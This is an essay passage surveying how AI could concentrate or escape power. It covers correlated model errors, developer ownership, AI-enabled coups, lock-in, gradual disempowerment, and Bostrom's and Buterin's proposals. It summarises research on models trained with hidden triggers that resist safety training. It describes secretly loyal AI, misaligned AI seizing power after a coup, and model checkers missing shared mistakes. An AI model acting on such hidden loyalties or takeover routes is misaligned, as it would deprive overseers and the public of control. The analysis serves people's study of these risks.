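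Smaller suppliers can matter too. On November 18, 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many people for several hours. A firm that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT may have lost access to both that morning.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Systems with separate owners and suppliers can still behave alike. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define "algorithmic monoculture" as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

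Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who would be worth $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000 to either firm. The firms choose in random order. Each firm can rely on its own interviewers, who rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, or on a shared algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, in which rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely.

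| | Rival uses its interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its interviewers | $224,150 | $222,880 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $227,660 | $223,580 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up $570 worse off than if neither had. The loss arises when a firm chooses second. If the first firm has taken the algorithm's top-ranked candidate, the second gets the next candidate on the same ranking, whereas separate interviewers would have given it an independent opinion.

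In this example the loss is about 0.25%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit for such losses in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Everyday inefficiency is probably a smaller concern than a flaw that affects every user of an algorithm at once.

Using models from different companies protects only partly against shared flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

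| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM results, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

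These results may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose them more often than chance predicts. Researchers have also found mistakes in the answer keys for questions of this kind. If two models agree on the right answer and the key is wrong, the method counts this as a shared error. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for long tasks. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions.

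They used those ratings to simulate hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% still got no interview when the firms used 20 different models. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections should be counted as harm.

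A second simulation gave each firm a single vacancy. The applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the latest model from each company. Those models had more errors in common than models chosen at random, but their better accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

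Shared errors are more worrying when one model checks another's work. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, each with four possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about ten tasks and give the same wrong answer on about three. If both are wrong on 50 tasks and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the check misses 30 mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that a human supervisor may be unable to tell this kind of failure from genuine agreement.

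Similarity between competing systems does not by itself give anyone control, so a system could pass the test for 2036 and still have the same weaknesses as its rivals. But similarity makes rivals less useful as backups. Distillation probably makes this worse, because a model trained on a competitor's answers can also learn its mistakes.

### Who controls the developers

A company with a fifth of the market may itself be controlled by very few people. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a share structure that gives outside shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own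 company, carries 50.1% of the vote.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to put profit before safety, but investors could also do little if the founders and trustees made a serious mistake.

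Control of the other leading developers is no more dispersed. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half at Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business. A few dozen people may therefore hold decisive power across five competing companies.

Formal power has limits, however, because leaders need others to carry out their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees had no vote, but the company could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of the employees' work, a similar threat would be much less effective.

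### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to governments. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, the troops they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. AI systems that could fight, administer and plan would remove the need for human soldiers and officials.

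"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Somebody could secretly train a system to serve their interests, and the hidden loyalty could spread if that system helped to build its successors. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that was much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons development. There is some experimental evidence that secret loyalties are feasible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

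Competition between developers would help with some of these dangers. If several companies have equally good models, no group has sole use of the best. Rival companies can also inspect one another's models for secret loyalties, though having more developers creates more places where somebody could insert them. Competition would do little to stop a president who ordered openly loyal systems for the army, because the president could buy them from any company that agreed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want rules against AI systems that help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful systems for several institutions at once.

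A human coup might also end with AI in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. Misaligned systems, which have goals their makers did not intend, would then have an unusually good opportunity to take power themselves.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

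Past dictatorships ended through foreign invasion, rebellion, the death of a leader or changes in people's values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all of these causes. A feature of the future is "locked in" once few of the earlier possibilities still have a realistic chance. Their argument has three steps:

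1. **Preserving the goals.** An institution could store detailed goals as digital data, or as whole AI minds that can judge new cases. It could keep many copies and correct errors by majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance that at least two are wrong is 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is 0.001%.
2. **Carrying them out.** AI systems would replace officials who have ambitions of their own. If a system's values might have drifted, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgment.
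3. **Preventing interference.** An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from growing. It could also spread copies of itself widely enough to survive natural disasters.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about the first and third steps. The second requires a way to give AI reliable goals, which nobody has yet. Majority voting can remove random drift but not drift that all the copies share, so correlated errors would matter here too. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that lock-in would be feasible for millions of years, and possibly trillions, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Holden Karnofsky's earlier essay, *Weak point in "most important century"*, describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. *AGI and Lock-in* defends the idea much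 more carefully, but the evidence is still theoretical.

Several competing powers could still produce lock-in by agreeing on a compromise and building AI systems with the military strength to enforce it, which would stop any side from later breaking its promise. Extreme dispersal could also be permanent, because independent groups that settled space in different directions might never again be able to act together. Lock-in is not always bad, since people could use the same methods to protect democratic voting or basic rights.

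### Outcomes that nobody chose

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how competition could cause people to lose control even if nobody sets out to take power. In his main story, companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and machinery, until they form a "production web" that needs no people.

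At first, people enjoy cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and countries that impose strict rules lose business to those that do not. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people already depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

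Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers replaced before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Replacing one reckless company would not stop it, because another would take its place. He therefore recommends weakening the competitive pressure as well as giving AI systems better goals.

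One objection is that a company with well-designed AI could automate just as fully, compete just as well and pass its profits to human shareholders. If so, competition would not have to push people out. The objection holds if good goals and human oversight barely slow a company's growth. Suppose one company grows 20% a year with careful oversight and an equally large rival grows 25% without it. After ten years, the careful company has 40% of their combined business. If the rival grows 50% a year instead, the careful company ends up with less than 10%. Regulators have much more time to respond in the first case.

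*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, governments and culture, arguing that they serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Wages have long made up around 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to oppose rules that would protect human jobs.

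People could become richer and less powerful at the same time, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If an economy grows tenfold while wages fall from 60% to 10% of income, total wages still rise by two-thirds. If the share falls to 3% instead, total wages halve, and people may struggle to afford land and energy that AI companies also want. Shares or government payments could make up the difference, but people would then depend on laws they had less power to defend. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this, since every owner could still have a reason to replace workers.

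*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios that assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new governments or attacks on data centres long before AI replaced everyone. But resistance would have to come early enough for a strike to stop production.

### The case for central coordination

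Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret or removed the materials, and cities would soon have begun to be destroyed.

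Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives. A few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million would do so, there are about 8,000 such people in the world.

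Threatening such people with punishment would not work, so Bostrom thinks a general solution would require extremely effective policing. He describes a "freedom tag", worn around everyone's neck, that streams video and sound to AI systems and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost about $1.1 trillion worldwide. Policing would not stop governments from attacking one another, so he also proposes strong global governance.

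Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and he doesn't judge whether these measures would be worth their dangers overall. A world government could become a single point of failure, and a harmful ideology that captured it might prevent anybody from ever trying an alternative. To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of surveillance. But he warns that governments might have only days or hours to respond to a black ball, so they would have to build the surveillance system in advance.

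### The case for decentralised defence

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) wants to make the world harder to attack without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, or d/acc. "Differential" means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He argues that without the emphasis on defence, decentralised technology leads to constant danger until somebody takes permanent control as a protector. Without decentralisation, the central authority can itself become the source of danger. Without acceleration, whoever secretly breaks an agreement to slow down gets ahead.

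Buterin (2025) gives disease as an example in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario in which AI kills humanity with engineered viruses. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would stop spreading. Any town could install air filters without a world government.

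Buterin also thinks that software will eventually favour defenders, because developers can use AI to find mistakes before they release a program. He wants people to have their own AI, even a slightly weaker one, to warn them when a persuasive AI is trying to manipulate them. He concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so helping a well-meaning company win the race could make the world less safe. But he does not favour speeding up the most advanced AI merely because it is open, and he describes his arguments as speculative.

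Buterin's emergency plan is surprisingly centralised. If legal liability proved too weak, he would equip industrial AI chips with hardware that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permission each week. The aim would be to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Any one of the bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so every system that relied on them would fail the second condition of the test for 2036. Small models on home computers would keep working, since consumer devices would be exempt.

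### Where the two sides disagree

Bostrom and Buterin mostly have different technologies in mind. Air filters and better software can make infections and break-ins rarer, but nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear explosion. Decentralised defence could therefore be enough against a civilisation-threatening technology that resembles a virus, but only preventing its use would help if it resembles a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Even where defence works, it may have to be nearly perfect. If 100 power stations each independently have a 99% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all survive is 37%. At 99.99% each, it is 99%.

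People also have to build the defences in time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that societies rarely build defences before a disaster and often fail to build them afterwards, as the limited response to Covid-19 suggests. This objection also applies to Bostrom's global governance, which would probably take even longer to establish.

Whether rivals can restrain one another depends on how close their capabilities are. The defenders Buterin describes can manage with the second-best AI if it is months behind, but perhaps not if research automation puts the leader several years ahead. They also need a system that can detect the leader's errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would also have made, and underrated stronger ones because it rejected correct answers that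 differed from its own. A weaker AI used to warn people about a stronger one could make both kinds of mistake.

Critch worries instead that competing companies keep one another from slowing down. Rivalry makes it harder for one company to dominate, but also harder for any company to be careful. Governments could make it easier to be careful by imposing the same safety rules on every company, which would require some central authority, but far less than the surveillance Bostrom describes.

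The fears about coups and gradual disempowerment both rest on the idea that people have power because others need their work. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since their governments can live on oil money instead of taxes. Many are dictatorships, which supports the idea. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive after a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, at least for decades. But Norway's government still needs soldiers, officials and engineers, whereas a fully automated state would not.

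### What would require far more capable AI

The dangers from shared factories, competing landlords and correlated errors exist today. The longer-term arguments depend, to very different degrees, on abilities that AI does not yet have.

| Claim | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| A small group could seize a country without much human help | Replace most of the soldiers and officials it needs |
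| Companies could grow without people | Run whole supply chains, including factories and mines |
| Most people could lose their economic bargaining power | Do most paid work more cheaply than people |
| An institution could last for millions of years | Do everything as well as humans, with goals that never drift |

Bostrom's argument does not strictly need advanced AI, because an ordinary discovery in biology could be a black ball. Buterin's argument also works in part without it, because air filters and better testing are useful now, but he relies on much faster progress for the strongest defences.

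A coup is the most likely of the four to become possible by 2036, because the plotters would not have to automate a whole country. They might need to control only enough drones to hold the capital and enough software to keep the ministries running for a few weeks.
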